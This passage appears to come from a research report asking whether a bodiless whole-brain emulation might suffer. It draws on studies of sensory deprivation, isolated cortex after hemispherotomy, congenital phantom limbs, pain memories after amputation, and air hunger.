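Most people enjoy floating in a dark, quiet pool of very salty water at about skin temperature, even though this removes more sensation than Hebb's cubicle did. In 2018, Justin Feinstein and colleagues had 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders float once for an hour, and the participants' anxiety fell sharply. Thirty people without anxiety also floated for comparison, but the study had no control condition, such as an hour of resting quietly elsewhere, so it can't show how much of the benefit came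 from floating itself. Another 2018 study by the team compared floating with watching a nature film in 31 people who were particularly frightened by the feelings of anxiety. Floating relaxed them more and made them more aware of their heartbeat and breathing, so the calm may depend partly on signals that a bodiless emulation wouldn't have.

Duration is one obvious reason for the different results. An hour of quiet can be pleasant even if three days would be unbearable. Consent and control matter too, since someone in a flotation tank has chosen to be there and can climb out.

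Expectations can produce symptoms of sensory deprivation even without any deprivation. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put 20 men, one at a time, in an ordinary well-lit room for four hours. Half first met an experimenter in a white coat, signed an alarming release form and saw a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button. The others heard that they were controls for a sensory deprivation experiment. The men given the frightening preparations showed more of these symptoms. Some of the distress at McGill could therefore have come from the students' expectations.

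An emulation could be worse off than the McGill students in each of these respects. It might not have agreed to the conditions or be able to stop them, and if it ran faster than a human brain, an afternoon's test could feel like weeks to it. A person who agreed to the scan and expected a brief loss of sensation might cope much better than one who woke up without sensation and without explanation. Giving the emulation a reliable way to pause itself would address its lack of control, even if it still lacked a good body.

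### Cortex cut off from everything else

A brain that received almost no input might not be distressed, because it might not be conscious. In *Are there islands of awareness?* (2020), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be conscious systems that neither receive anything from the outside world nor act on it. One of their possible examples was the cortex disconnected by a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons isolate much or all of one hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply.

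Bayne, Seth and Massimini later worked with Colombo, Favaro and others to record from such cortex. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025) compared scalp recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The isolated cortex developed large slow waves, at fewer than two cycles per second, while the other side of the brain stayed awake. The team also measured how steeply the strength of the brain waves fell as their frequency rose, which is a good guide to whether a person is conscious. On this measure, the isolated cortex resembled a healthy child's brain in deep sleep. The team made the later recordings between about seven months and three years after surgery, so this state can persist long after the operation.

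During slow waves, neurons repeatedly fall silent together, which interrupts the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness requires. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. They don't rule it out, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves.

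The evidence from brain scans is less clear. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports that a computer classifier matched the isolated hemispheres of two children with the brains of minimally conscious patients. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere of people* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) examines the default-mode network, a set of regions that is active during daydreaming and remembering. In the eight isolated hemispheres intact enough to analyse, activity in these regions still rose and fell together, as it does in healthy people, but the usual opposition between the network and some other regions was weaker.

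Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It can also keep working under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep, so its survival is only weak evidence against the unconsciousness that the slow waves suggest. The isolated cortex is more likely to be unconscious than to be dreaming or in pain.

A whole-brain emulation would include the thalamus and the brainstem, so it might not produce the same slow waves. Hemispherotomy cuts the cortex off from the senses, the thalamus, and the brainstem systems that keep it awake. Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves to the loss of the thalamic and brainstem inputs, because the healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the other side and didn't slow down significantly.

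Experiments on cats suggest that wakefulness depends on where the brain is disconnected from the body. In the 1930s the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the top of the spinal cord, about where a brain-only emulation would stop, and the brain continued to alternate between sleep and waking. When he cut higher, through the midbrain, it stayed in a sleep-like state. In the late 1950s Giuseppe Moruzzi's group in Pisa cut between these two levels, through the middle of the brainstem. The brain then received input only from sight and smell, but its electrical activity resembled that of waking most of the time.

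An emulation of the cortex alone might therefore fall into something like deep sleep, while an emulation of the whole brain would probably wake up. A developer could also accidentally remove the protection this sleep-like state provides. Slow waves look like a fault in an emulation that is supposed to be awake, and the obvious fix, adding a steady stimulating signal, might produce a conscious mind with no body.

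### Is lost input painful by itself?

Losing sensation for a few hours almost certainly doesn't cause pain in most people. Nerve blocks remove nearly all the input from a limb, and they commonly produce phantoms but rarely pain. This is strong evidence against premise 3 as an explanation of the high rate of phantom limb pain, and it suggests that a bodiless emulation wouldn't be in agony as soon as it started running.

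The premise is harder to reject when the loss lasts longer. Waterman and GL have lived with their losses for decades but kept their pain and temperature fibres, while people under a complete block lose those fibres' signals for less than a day. No uninjured adult has lost all sensation for months, which is long enough for neurons to become more sensitive in response. Blocks and flotation tanks also don't remove the chemical signals that the brain receives from the blood.

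Distress without pain is a more serious possibility. Waterman's first months and the McGill experiments suggest that people can find a loss of sensory input very hard to bear, particularly when they have no explanation for it or control over it. An emulation's operators could give it an explanation and some control, but only if they knew it was awake.

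## Phantom limbs in people born without a limb

Some people born without an arm or leg report feeling the missing limb. Unlike the phantoms of amputees and people under a nerve block, theirs could not come from years of normal feeling in that limb. If a brain can represent a limb it never had, part of the body schema is probably innate, and an emulation might expect a body even if nobody had ever simulated one for it.

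### How common these phantoms are

In 1961 Sidney Weinstein and Eugene Sersen reported phantoms in five of 30 people born without all or part of a limb. Many doctors had assumed such phantoms were impossible. By 1964 their group had found 18 cases among 101 people.

In the best-known study, Melzack and colleagues (1997) asked 125 people about phantoms. All had been born without a limb or had lost one before the age of six. About 20% of those born without a limb had felt a phantom, compared with about half of those who had lost one.

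Wilkins, McGrath and colleagues found a lower rate when they surveyed 60 Canadians aged 8 to 18 for *Phantom limb sensations and phantom limb pain in child and adolescent amputees* (1998). Two of the 27 born without a limb (7%) had felt a phantom, compared with 23 of the 33 who had lost a limb (70%). The 7% could be too high, because most of the 247 families invited didn't take part, and five parents declined, saying their child was born without the limb and had no phantom. But the sample of 27 is so small that the true rate could also be above 20%.

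Thanner (2022) reports in *Neural activity and motor behaviours in subjects with congenital limb deficiency* that several brain-imaging studies found no phantoms in people born without a limb. Those studies were small. Funk, Shiffrar and Brugger (2005) also complain in *Hand movement observation by individuals born without hands* that researchers sometimes didn't ask about phantoms because they assumed there couldn't be any.

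Surgery makes the rates harder to interpret. Some people born with a malformed limb later have an operation on it, for instance to make a prosthesis fit better. Thanner describes a 1994 report in which every participant's phantom began only after an injury or a further operation on the stump. Those phantoms, like an amputee's, could depend on a damaged nerve.

### How often they hurt

*Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees* (Diers, Schredl and colleagues, 2025) compares people who lost a limb at different ages, using a German survey. It includes only people who remembered at least some of their dreams.

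| When the limb was lost | People | Had phantom pain | Had dreamt of an intact body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before birth, no later surgery on it | 50 | 0% | 30% |
| Before birth, with later surgery on it | 25 | 8% | 48% |
| From birth to age 2 | 35 | 6% | 31% |
| Age 3 to 4 | 34 | 9% | 56% |
| Age 5 to 6 | 38 | 29% | 53% |
| After age 18 | 1,533 | 67% | 75% |

Among people born without a limb, none of the 50 who had no surgery on it had phantom pain. The true rate could be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the rate in adult amputees. Two of the 25 who had surgery did have phantom pain. The surgery might have caused this, but with numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

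Wilkins and colleagues studied 27 children born without a limb and found phantom pain in one. The child rated it 7 out of 10, but it came only about once a month and lasted minutes. The child also had stump pain.

These results are good evidence that a brain can go a lifetime without signals from a limb and not produce pain. The 50 people in the German survey were 49 years old on average, so they had lacked those signals for far longer than any nerve block lasts. But their brains had developed without the limb, and a brain that has learned to expect one might react differently. The rise in pain with age at amputation fits that idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that injured nerves cause less lasting pain in young children.

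### The case of AZ

In 2000 Peter Brugger and his colleagues in Zurich published a study of AZ, a 44-year-old woman born without forearms or legs. She had felt phantom forearms, hands, legs and feet for as long as she could remember. She could move her phantom fingers at will, and she felt no pain or temperature in her phantom limbs.

When AZ moved her phantom fingers in a brain scanner, activity rose in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and in the parietal cortex, which contributes to the sense of the body's position. It did not rise in the primary sensory and motor areas, which normally contain the maps of the hand. But when Brugger's team applied magnetic pulses through the scalp to the sensorimotor cortex on one side, she felt sensations in the phantom fingers and hand on the opposite side.

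In *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, Reilly and Sirigu (2011) used the same technique on four people born without a hand. The pulses made muscles in their arms contract but never made them feel the missing hand. So AZ's brain seems to have a representation of hands that many people born without them lack, or at least can't consciously feel.

Funk and colleagues later compared AZ with CL, a man born without arms who had never felt a phantom, by showing each of them two alternating photographs that differed only in the position of a hand or arm. When the photographs alternate quickly, people see the arm take the shortest route between the two positions, even if a real joint couldn't move that way. When they alternate slowly, people with normal limbs tend to see a longer but anatomically possible route, presumably because the brain uses knowledge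 about moving an arm.

AZ's responses changed with speed much as those of six people with normal limbs did. CL saw the impossible route at every speed. Funk and colleagues suggest that years of moving phantom arms may have shaped AZ's vision as moving real arms would. However, AZ has short upper arms, while CL has no shoulder joints, so some of AZ's knowledge could come from moving the parts she has.

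### Is the body schema innate?

According to the innate-schema hypothesis, genes largely determine the wiring of circuits that represent a complete human body. These circuits can make a person feel a limb even if the brain has never received a signal from it. Experience can strengthen, weaken or alter the representation but isn't needed to create it.

Melzack's neuromatrix theory is the best-known version. In Scientific American, he supports it with the case of an 11-year-old girl born without forearms or hands, who learned arithmetic by counting on her phantom fingers. He also describes an engineer born without a lower leg, whose phantom disappears for a few hours once or twice a week and who is always pleased when it comes back.

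The hypothesis has to explain why most people born without a limb never feel a phantom. Melzack and his colleagues accepted that genes can't be the only cause, because then either everyone born without a limb would have a phantom or no one would. Experience might suppress an innate representation in most people, but then the hypothesis is hard to test, because it fits both people who have phantoms and people who don't.

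Discover's *Can a limb that never existed become a phantom limb* describes another often-cited case, a woman known as RN who was born with a malformed right hand that had no index finger, and who lost the hand after a car crash at 18. More than 35 years later she had a painful phantom hand with all five fingers. Her doctors, Paul McGeoch and V. S. Ramachandran, trained her with a mirror that made her left hand appear where she felt the phantom. The Psychologist reports that after two weeks all five phantom fingers felt the normal length and the pain had gone.

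McGeoch and Ramachandran concluded that the brain has an innate template of a hand, which RN's deformed hand had been suppressing. But RN had spent her life seeing and using a normal left hand, and then practised with its reflection for half an hour a day. Her brain could have learned from this what a five-fingered hand is like.

### Other explanations

People born without a limb might learn to feel a phantom limb by watching other people. Melzack's group described a 14-year-old boy with no right forearm who felt a phantom hand when he played with his friends and looked at their arms. Watching a movement also activates some of the brain areas used to perform it, including premotor and parietal areas like those active in AZ. Vision does affect her phantoms, which vanish when she looks at herself in a mirror.

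But nearly everyone born without an arm sees other people's arms every day, and most, like CL, don't develop phantoms. Funk and colleagues suggest that seeing other people's limbs produces phantoms only in people whose brains closely connect seeing a movement with making one. A vivid phantom in someone born both blind and without the limb would be strong evidence against this visual explanation.

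The dream reports are ambiguous in the same way. Among people born without a limb who had no surgery on it, three in ten had dreamt of having a whole body. Diers and colleagues also cite two studies in which people paralysed from birth mostly dreamt of bodies without a disability. Either an innate schema or a lifetime of seeing other people walk could produce such dreams.

In someone born without one hand, signals from the intact hand could help build a representation of the missing one, because the two halves of the brain are connected. *A critical review of congenital phantom limb cases* (Price, 2006) includes this mechanism in a theory that the body image is learned both before and after birth. The mechanism is a plausible explanation for a phantom that matches the intact limb, but not for AZ or the girl who counted on her phantom fingers, because neither had a hand.

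A prosthesis could also teach the brain to expect a limb, since the wearer can see it, move it and feel it press on the stump. The evidence is mixed. In Wilkins' study, using a prosthesis was one trigger of phantom pain for the child who had it. For the two children with non-painful phantoms, *not* wearing one was among the most common triggers, perhaps because taking off a familiar prosthesis is a little like losing a limb.

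Suggestion may explain some reports. A child asked what a missing hand feels like may try to give the adult an answer. One parent refused to take part in Wilkins' survey for fear that talking about phantoms would cause them. Suggestion could inflate the survey rates, but it explains AZ's results with the photographs less convincingly, because she would have had to know which route people with arms see at each speed.

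Finally, the brain might learn about limbs in the womb. Fetuses move their arms by ten weeks, and feedback from these movements could help form the body schema. Bands of tissue in the womb can also cut off a limb that has started to grow, so some people "born without a limb" may be very early amputees. CL's mother had taken thalidomide, a drug that disrupts limb formation, while the cause of AZ's condition is unknown. AZ may therefore have once had the beginnings of limbs while CL didn't, though nobody has shown this.

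None of these explanations accounts for every case. Most likely, genes and early movement provide a rough plan for controlling limbs, and in a minority of people, sight and practice turn that plan into the feeling of a limb. AZ's case is good evidence that someone can feel hands without having used them, but it doesn't show that her genes alone were responsible.

### The cortex of people born with one hand

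An adult's hand map survives amputation largely intact. If the map were entirely innate, people born without a hand should have one too.

Wesselink and colleagues (2019), in *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation*, looked for a separate pattern of activity for each finger in the area of cortex that would normally serve the missing hand. They found these patterns in amputees but not in people born with one hand. The amputees had them decades after losing the hand and, according to eLife's *Brain hand 'map' is maintained in amputees*, even when they could no longer feel their phantom hand move.

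This comparison could have been unfair, because amputees can try to move a phantom hand, while people who have never felt one can only imagine doing so. So the team used a second task that everyone could do. In people with two hands, moving the fingers of one hand also produces finger patterns in the cortical area for the other hand. Amputees still had these patterns when they moved their remaining hand, but the patterns were much weaker in people born with one hand. *Does Ipsilateral Remapping Following Hand Loss Impact Motor Control* (2024) reports a similar result, although the groups did not differ in the physical connections between the two hand areas.

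These findings count against a detailed hand map that develops regardless of experience, but they don't rule out a rougher innate plan, especially one outside the primary sensory and motor areas. None of Wesselink's participants born with one hand had phantoms, so the results might differ in someone like AZ.

In people born with one hand, the cortical area for the missing hand responds to other parts of the body, such as the feet, lips and remaining part of the arm. Hahamy, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *Representation of Multiple Body Parts in the Missing-Hand Territory of Congenital One-Handers*, proposed that the area serves whichever parts the person uses in place of the hand. But in another study, of people born without either hand who used their feet instead, the area also responded to the shoulder. Neighbouring parts of the cortical map don't simply expand into the area either.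 *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex* reports that the lips and tongue activated the missing hand's area more than usual, while the forehead's area, which is right next to it, had shifted away.

Tucciarelli, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development*, studied when these changes happen. They compared 16 children aged five to seven and 16 adults, all born with one hand, with two-handed people of similar ages. Videos showed that the children born with one hand used their legs, feet and torso for everyday tasks much more than the adults did. The researchers also scanned participants' brains while small devices vibrated against different parts of the body. The whole body map had already changed in the children, and it was much the same in the adults despite their different habits.

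The team's computer model could account for the overall change through homeostatic plasticity, the slow process by which neurons that receive too little input become more sensitive. Differences in how people used their bodies explained some of the variation between individuals. Tucciarelli and colleagues also cite work showing that monkeys are born with hand maps. But those monkeys had hands in the womb, so their maps could have formed through a combination of genes and early signals.

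### Emulations with and without a bodily past

A scan of an adult with a whole body would copy the body schema whether it is innate or learned. The low rate of phantoms in people born without a limb is therefore no reason to expect a low rate in the resulting emulation. Amputees and people under nerve blocks are better comparisons, and their experiences suggest that the emulation would quite likely feel phantom limbs at first.

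The result could differ for an emulation of someone like CL. A standard virtual body with two arms might feel strange to the emulation, while a body without arms would match the one it knew.

An emulation might instead develop in software from something like a newborn's brain and never have a body. Whether it would still feel one depends on what explains congenital phantoms. If the body schema is innate, the emulation could feel a body regardless of its experience. If people learn phantoms by watching others, it might acquire a phantom body from videos of people moving. If the schema depends on movement in the womb, the emulation would have no schema unless its developers had simulated that stage.

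The evidence suggests that phantom limbs would be less likely in this emulation than in one scanned from an adult, but it doesn't show how much less likely. Phantom limb pain seems unlikely, and this prediction is firmer because such pain is so rare in people born without a limb. However, those people had the rest of a body, which sent signals to the cortex that would normally serve the missing hand. A brain that developed without any bodily signals might not organise itself normally. Evidence about limbs is also a poor guide to functions such as breathing, which a newborn's brain must control from the first minutes after birth.

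Developers could also give an emulation an adult's body schema by accident if they took its starting connections from scans of adults instead of simulating development from the beginning. Those connections would include what the adults had learned from their own bodies.

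## Pain before amputation and its return in the phantom

Pain may be among the things an adult brain has learned from its body. Some amputees feel an ulcer, a surgical wound or an ingrown toenail in a phantom foot, much as they once felt it in the real one. If a brain can retain an old pain and reproduce it without the limb, an emulation could inherit pain from its donor, the person whose brain was scanned.

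### What an old pain leaves behind

A person can consciously remember that a foot ulcer burned without feeling anything there now. In a somatosensory pain memory, the person feels pain again, in the same place and with the same quality as before. Pain can also cause sensitisation, a lasting increase in how strongly neurons respond to signals. Sensitisation doesn't preserve the earlier pain's location or quality, so it can make later pain more likely or more severe without making it resemble the earlier pain.

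Sensitisation is best understood in the dorsal horn, and Nikolajsen (2012) describes the process in a thesis on pain after amputation. Dorsal horn neurons have channels called NMDA receptors, which magnesium normally plugs. A long barrage of pain signals activates these channels and sets off chemical reactions inside the cell. An enzyme involved in these reactions then alters the channels so that they release the magnesium, which makes the neuron easier to excite.

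The evidence from amputees is mixed. Nikolajsen's team tested 35 patients before surgery. Those whose limbs were more sensitive to pressure had more phantom pain a week after amputation, but not six months after. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, relieved phantom pain better than saline in 11 amputees, but three trials of memantine, which blocks the same receptors, found no benefit. Ketamine also acts on the brain, so the relief doesn't show where any sensitisation was.

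### How often old pains return

Katz and Melzack, in *Pain 'memories' in phantom limbs* (1990), interviewed 68 amputees an average of about five years after amputation. Of the 44 who said the limb had hurt around the time of the operation, 25 (57%) still felt at least one of those pains in the phantom. They counted only people who were certain that the phantom pain matched the earlier pain in both location and quality.

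Some descriptions were very specific. One man had spent 18 months in hospital with a leg wound after a motorcycle accident, and a surgeon had once opened the leg without an anaesthetic. He often woke at night in a panic, feeling the same wound in his phantom shin as if doctors and nurses were working on it.

Nearly all the returning pains had been present around the time of amputation. Only six people felt a pain that had stopped before then, and how long a pain had lasted made no clear difference. *Effect of pain on deafferentation-induced modulation of somatosensory evoked potentials* cites other clinical studies with the same pattern. Katz and Melzack describe a similar result in rats. The rats injured themselves sooner when researchers injected an irritant into a paw an hour before cutting the sensory roots, but an injection four weeks before had little effect. Self-injury is a doubtful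 sign of pain in a numb limb, so this result adds only a little support.

The surgeon René Leriche described one exception, a patient whose ulcers near the Achilles tendon had healed completely before an unrelated amputation. Six years later, an injection into the stump brought the pain of the ulcers back permanently.

Katz and Melzack's interviewees had to compare a present pain with one they remembered, sometimes from decades earlier. Katz and Melzack argue that people remember the quality of a pain fairly well, but they accept that some interviewees may have seen a resemblance because they wanted an explanation. A better method is to record the pain before the amputation.

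Jensen and colleagues (1985) compared pain before and after amputation in 58 people who lost a leg. Eight days after the operation, 36% had phantom pain that matched their earlier pain in both location and quality. At six months and at two years, only 10% did. Katz and Melzack objected that the study used just three broad locations and 14 descriptive words, too few to capture a pain as specific as a blister on the heel. They also pointed out that 17 of the patients had no pain on the day before surgery. Both objections are reasonable, so the true figure could be above 10%.

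Nikolajsen, Ilkjær and colleagues (1997) kept more detailed records in *The influence of preamputation pain on postamputation stump and phantom pain*. They questioned 56 patients before leg amputation and three times in the six months afterwards, recording where the pain was and how patients described it, both in their own words and from standard lists. At six months, 41% said their phantom pain was like their pain before the amputation. But when the team compared the records, the two pains were no more alike in these patients than in those who had noticed no similarity.

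Most likely, many patients misremembered the earlier pain, perhaps because their current pain influenced the memory. If so, Katz and Melzack's 57% is probably much too high. Some old pains do seem to persist, and a vague memory doesn't easily explain a report as specific as the man's shin wound. But somatosensory pain memories are probably uncommon more than a few months after amputation.

### Earlier pain as a risk factor

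Pain before amputation could still make phantom pain more likely, even if the two feel different. The association that Limakatso and colleagues reported comes from four studies with 626 people, according to *Making sense of phantom limb pain* (2022). The association seems to weaken with time. Nikolajsen's patients with moderate or severe pain before amputation had phantom pain more often at one week and three months, but not at six months. Jensen's study found the association at six months but not at two years. However, a later study of 57 people found that worse pain before amputation predicted phantom pain two years afterward.

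The association may not be causal. *Making sense of phantom limb pain* suggests that genes or psychological vulnerability could make some people prone to pain both before and after losing a limb. Many people with no earlier pain also develop phantom pain. In a study of 40 people who had lost arms in Sierra Leone's civil war, about half had lost the arm at the moment of injury. The others had it amputated in hospital an average of ten days later, presumably after a great deal of pain, but they were no more likely to develop phantom pain.

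### Can pain relief prevent phantom pain?

If earlier pain does cause phantom pain, relieving it before the amputation should help. The three best-known trials gave very different results.

| Trial | Patients | Treatment before amputation | Phantom pain at six months, treated | Phantom pain at six months, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach (1988) | 25 | Epidural for three days | 0% | 36% |
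| Nikolajsen (1997) | 60 | Epidural for about 18 hours | 81% | 55% |
| Karanikolas (2011) | 65 | Epidural or intravenous fentanyl for two days | 29% | 75% |

Bach's result is the least reliable. The researchers assigned patients to treatments by year of birth and did not describe any blinding. They also excluded patients who were still in pain despite the epidural, according to *Do We Have the Tools to Prevent Phantom Limb Pain*, a 2011 editorial. That left 11 treated patients, all of whom had responded well.

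*Randomised trial of epidural bupivacaine and morphine* (Nikolajsen, Ilkjaer and colleagues, 1997) used a stronger, double-blind design. One group received an anaesthetic and morphine through the epidural before and during surgery. The other received saline through the epidural, with morphine by mouth or injection. After surgery, everyone had epidural pain relief. Phantom pain was about equally common in the two groups at one week (52% with the treatment and 56% without) and at a year (75% and 69%). The treated group did worse at three and six months, but this could be chance. The 69% represents 11 of 16 people, so about half of the comparison group's original 31 were no longer taking part at a year.

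Karanikolas and colleagues compared four good methods of pain relief with the usual treatment at their hospital. According to the registry entry *Optimized perioperative analgesia reduces the prevalence and the intensity of phantom pain*, treatment began 48 hours before surgery and continued for 48 hours after it. Patients who controlled their own supply of fentanyl, an opioid, seemed to benefit as much as those with epidurals. But the usual treatment relieved pain poorly. Just before amputation, the median pain score in the comparison group was 70 out of 100, against 0 to 20 in the other groups. The comparison group also had only 12 people at six months.

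The trials conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Karanikolas compared good and bad pain relief over several days, while Nikolajsen's two groups differed only until the end of surgery. Both results make sense if pain in the days after an amputation matters most. In a commentary, Katz separates the effect of pain before an amputation from the effect of the signals sent when surgeons cut through the limb. Most of these trials treated both at once, so they can't show which mattered.

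A day or two of epidural relief may also come too late to prevent sensitisation, because many patients have been in pain for months or years. Nikolajsen adds that the injured nerves probably keep sending pain signals after the epidural ends. In a review of 150 amputations, the choice between epidural, spinal and general anaesthesia made no difference to phantom pain two years later. This is some evidence against Katz and Melzack's suggestion that blocking the spinal cord during surgery would stop pain memories from forming.

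A catheter beside the cut nerve can relieve pain for longer. Borghi and colleagues (2010) gave 71 amputees an anaesthetic this way for a median of 30 days, restarting it whenever the phantom pain returned. A year after amputation, only 3% had severe or intolerable phantom pain. The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and Nikolajsen estimates that only 5% to 10% of amputees have severe phantom pain anyway. Laloo and colleagues (2021) reviewed ten studies of nerve catheters, with 731 patients. According to *Pharmacological Therapies for Pain Management in Patients With Amputation*, they found that the catheters reduced early pain and the need for morphine, but found no evidence that they reduced phantom pain.

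Cryoneurolysis, or freezing a nerve, can block it for weeks or months until its fibres grow back. In *Ultrasound-Guided Percutaneous Cryoneurolysis for Perioperative Analgesia Following Major Lower Extremity Amputation*, Finneran, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) froze the main leg nerves of four patients around the time of surgery and gave three others a sham treatment. The treated patients had less pain in the first three weeks. At one year, the team could reach only two treated patients and no one from the sham group. Neither of the two had phantom pain.

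In *Early application of cryoanalgesia to the brachial plexus*, O'Connor, Houseman and colleagues (2022) describe a woman whose nerves they froze three days after she lost an arm in a car crash. She felt phantom pain occasionally during rehabilitation but had none at six months. One patient can't show that the freezing prevented lasting pain, since many amputees never have it.

Freezing nerves has worked poorly against established phantom pain. *Treatment of residual and phantom limb pain using percutaneous ablation* (Murray, Pauli and Catapano, 2026) reports a trial of 144 leg amputees whose median pain before treatment was 5 out of 10. Four months later it was 4.3 after freezing and 4.5 after a sham procedure. The probe may not have frozen the thick nerves of the leg all the way through, and it would have left the dorsal root ganglia untouched.

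Relieving pain before an amputation is worthwhile for its own sake. The evidence that it prevents long-term phantom pain is weak, mainly because nobody has run a large trial in which good pain relief begins weeks before surgery.

### Old pain that still stops under a block

Vaso and colleagues saw no obvious "pain memory" in their patients. Their spinal blocks worked as well in a man who had lost a leg 30 years earlier as in one who had lost a leg five days earlier.

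Nikolajsen describes a natural experiment that supports the same conclusion. A woman had phantom pain after losing a leg at the age of five. When she was 65, a tumour began to press on the nerve roots at the base of her spine, and the pain gradually disappeared. The pain gradually came back after surgeons removed the tumour. Sixty years after the amputation, it still seemed to depend on signals through those roots.

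This evidence doesn't rule out pain memories. Vaso and colleagues did not report whether their patients' phantom pains resembled earlier ones. A stored pain might also need a trigger. *Psychological Factors Associated with Phantom Limb Pain* describes Katz and Melzack's idea that signals from the stump can set off a pain stored in the nervous system. If so, a block would stop the pain without erasing the memory.

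A few cases are harder to explain this way. Katz and Melzack cite a patient of the neurologist Peter Nathan who still felt the pain of an ingrown toenail after a complete break in the spinal cord. The pain presumably arose above the break, as does other pain felt below a severed cord, but one case can't show that such memories are common.

### The donor's pain at the time of the scan

Nobody has scanned a person in pain and run the scan as an emulation, so any account of what the emulation would feel is inference. A sufficiently detailed scan would copy synaptic strengths and the chemical state of cells, including any sensitisation. A scan of the wiring alone would probably miss changes such as the loss of magnesium from NMDA receptors. In a brain-only emulation, the copied sensitisation would be in the brainstem, thalamus or cortex, not in the dorsal horn.

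Suppose Maria and Tom have each had severe pain in the left foot for a year because of poor circulation. Researchers scan Maria's brain while she is in pain. They scan Tom's after a nerve catheter has kept his foot almost painless for six weeks. Both emulations would remember the year of pain, but neither would include the diseased foot or its nerves.

If the software supplied no signals from the body, Maria's emulation might feel immediate relief, as Vaso's patients did. The main danger is a somatosensory memory of the pain that needs no signal from the foot. Katz and Melzack speculate that normal signals from the body suppress such memories, which can return when those signals are lost. If they are right, the lack of signals could cause Maria's emulation to feel the old pain. Tom's emulation would be at lower risk if the memory fades once the pain stops, which is plausible because pains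 that had ended before amputation rarely returned.

A simulated body could cause a different problem if Maria's brain is sensitised, because ordinary touch signals from a healthy virtual foot might hurt. Tom's emulation would be less likely to have this problem only if six weeks without pain is enough to reverse the sensitisation. The nearest evidence comes from Ilfeld and colleagues, who tested a six-day block. Its benefit seemed to outlast the drug by weeks but not by a year.

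The kind of pain relief would matter too. If Tom's doctors had given him high doses of opioids instead of a nerve block, his brain would have adapted to the drug, and the scan would copy that adaptation. Unless the software also simulated the drug's effects, his emulation might start in withdrawal. A nerve block avoids this problem, but six weeks of numbness could also change his brain. A scan from before the illness, if one existed, would avoid both problems.

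## Air hunger and other missing signals from inside the body

Maria's and Tom's emulations could both be free of foot pain and still feel as if they were suffocating. Phantom limb pain seems to depend mostly on nerves and ganglia that a brain-only emulation would leave out, but the sensors and circuits behind the feeling of suffocation are largely in the brainstem, which the emulation would include.

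Physiologists use the term air hunger for the urge to breathe that grows during a long breath hold. It differs from the sense of effort of working the breathing muscles hard. *Air Hunger* (2021), a review by Robert Banzett's group, describes an experiment in which healthy people had a much stronger emotional reaction to the most air hunger they could tolerate than to the hardest breathing they could manage.

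### Drive and feedback

The brain seems to produce air hunger by comparing how strongly it is driving the breathing muscles with how much the lungs are moving. The likely sequence is:

1. Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and makes the fluid around the brain more acidic.
2. Chemoreceptors, cells that respond to this change, fire faster. The main group is the retrotrapezoid nucleus in the lower brainstem.
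3. The brainstem's breathing circuits send stronger commands to the diaphragm and chest muscles.
4. A copy of these commands travels up through the midbrain and thalamus to the insula.
5. Stretch receptors in the lungs send signals through the vagus nerve as each breath inflates the lungs. If these signals are too weak for the strength of the commands, the person feels air hunger.

Low oxygen can start the same process through the carotid bodies, small sensors in the neck whose nerve fibres enter the brainstem. *Hypoxic and hypercapnic drives to breathe generate equivalent levels of air hunger* (Moosavi, Golestanian and colleagues, 2003) found that low oxygen and high carbon dioxide cause equal air hunger when they drive breathing equally strongly.

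Brain scans support parts of this sequence. In *Neuroimaging of cerebral activations and deactivations associated with hypercapnia* (2001), activity rose in the pons and midbrain when nine young adults inhaled carbon dioxide. *Air Hunger* compares 16 imaging studies of uncomfortable breathing, and the insula was active in all of them. It is unclear whether the lung signals reduce air hunger in the brainstem or in the cortex, but a whole-brain emulation would contain both regions.

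People with congenital central hypoventilation, a rare condition in which carbon dioxide doesn't stimulate breathing, show that air hunger requires the drive to breathe. Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993) studied five such patients aged 8 to 17 in *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*. According to *The Relationship Between Respiratory-Related Premotor Potentials and Small Perturbations in Ventilation*, people with the condition feel no breathlessness even at high levels of carbon dioxide. An emulation whose brainstem cells didn't respond to carbon dioxide might also be spared air hunger.

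### Paralysed volunteers and people with high cord injuries

Physiologists used to think that air hunger came from the breathing muscles. In early experiments, completely paralysed people tolerated long pauses in breathing, which suggested that people wouldn't feel breathless if their muscles couldn't contract.

Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990), in *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, tested whether air hunger persists during paralysis. They paralysed four healthy volunteers with a drug, without sedating them, and used a ventilator to give them breaths of a fixed size at a fixed rate. The team secretly varied the carbon dioxide in the gas and asked the volunteers to rate their air hunger every 45 seconds. When carbon dioxide at the end of each breath was at a median of 35 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the volunteers felt little or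 no air hunger. At 44 mmHg, all four reported severe air hunger. They had given the same ratings at almost the same levels before the paralysis.

A separate team repeated the experiment with three volunteers (Gandevia, Killian and colleagues, 1993, *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*). The volunteers reported severe breathlessness at average carbon dioxide pressures of 42 to 52 mmHg, depending on how the carbon dioxide rose. Paralysis made no significant difference to these levels and didn't let the volunteers hold their breath for longer.

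Drugs of this kind have the side effect of dampening the carotid bodies, according to *Recovery of the Acute Hypoxic Ventilatory Response*. Banzett's volunteers were also breathing extra oxygen, which has the same effect. Most of their air hunger must therefore have started with chemoreceptors inside the brain, which makes the results more relevant to emulations.

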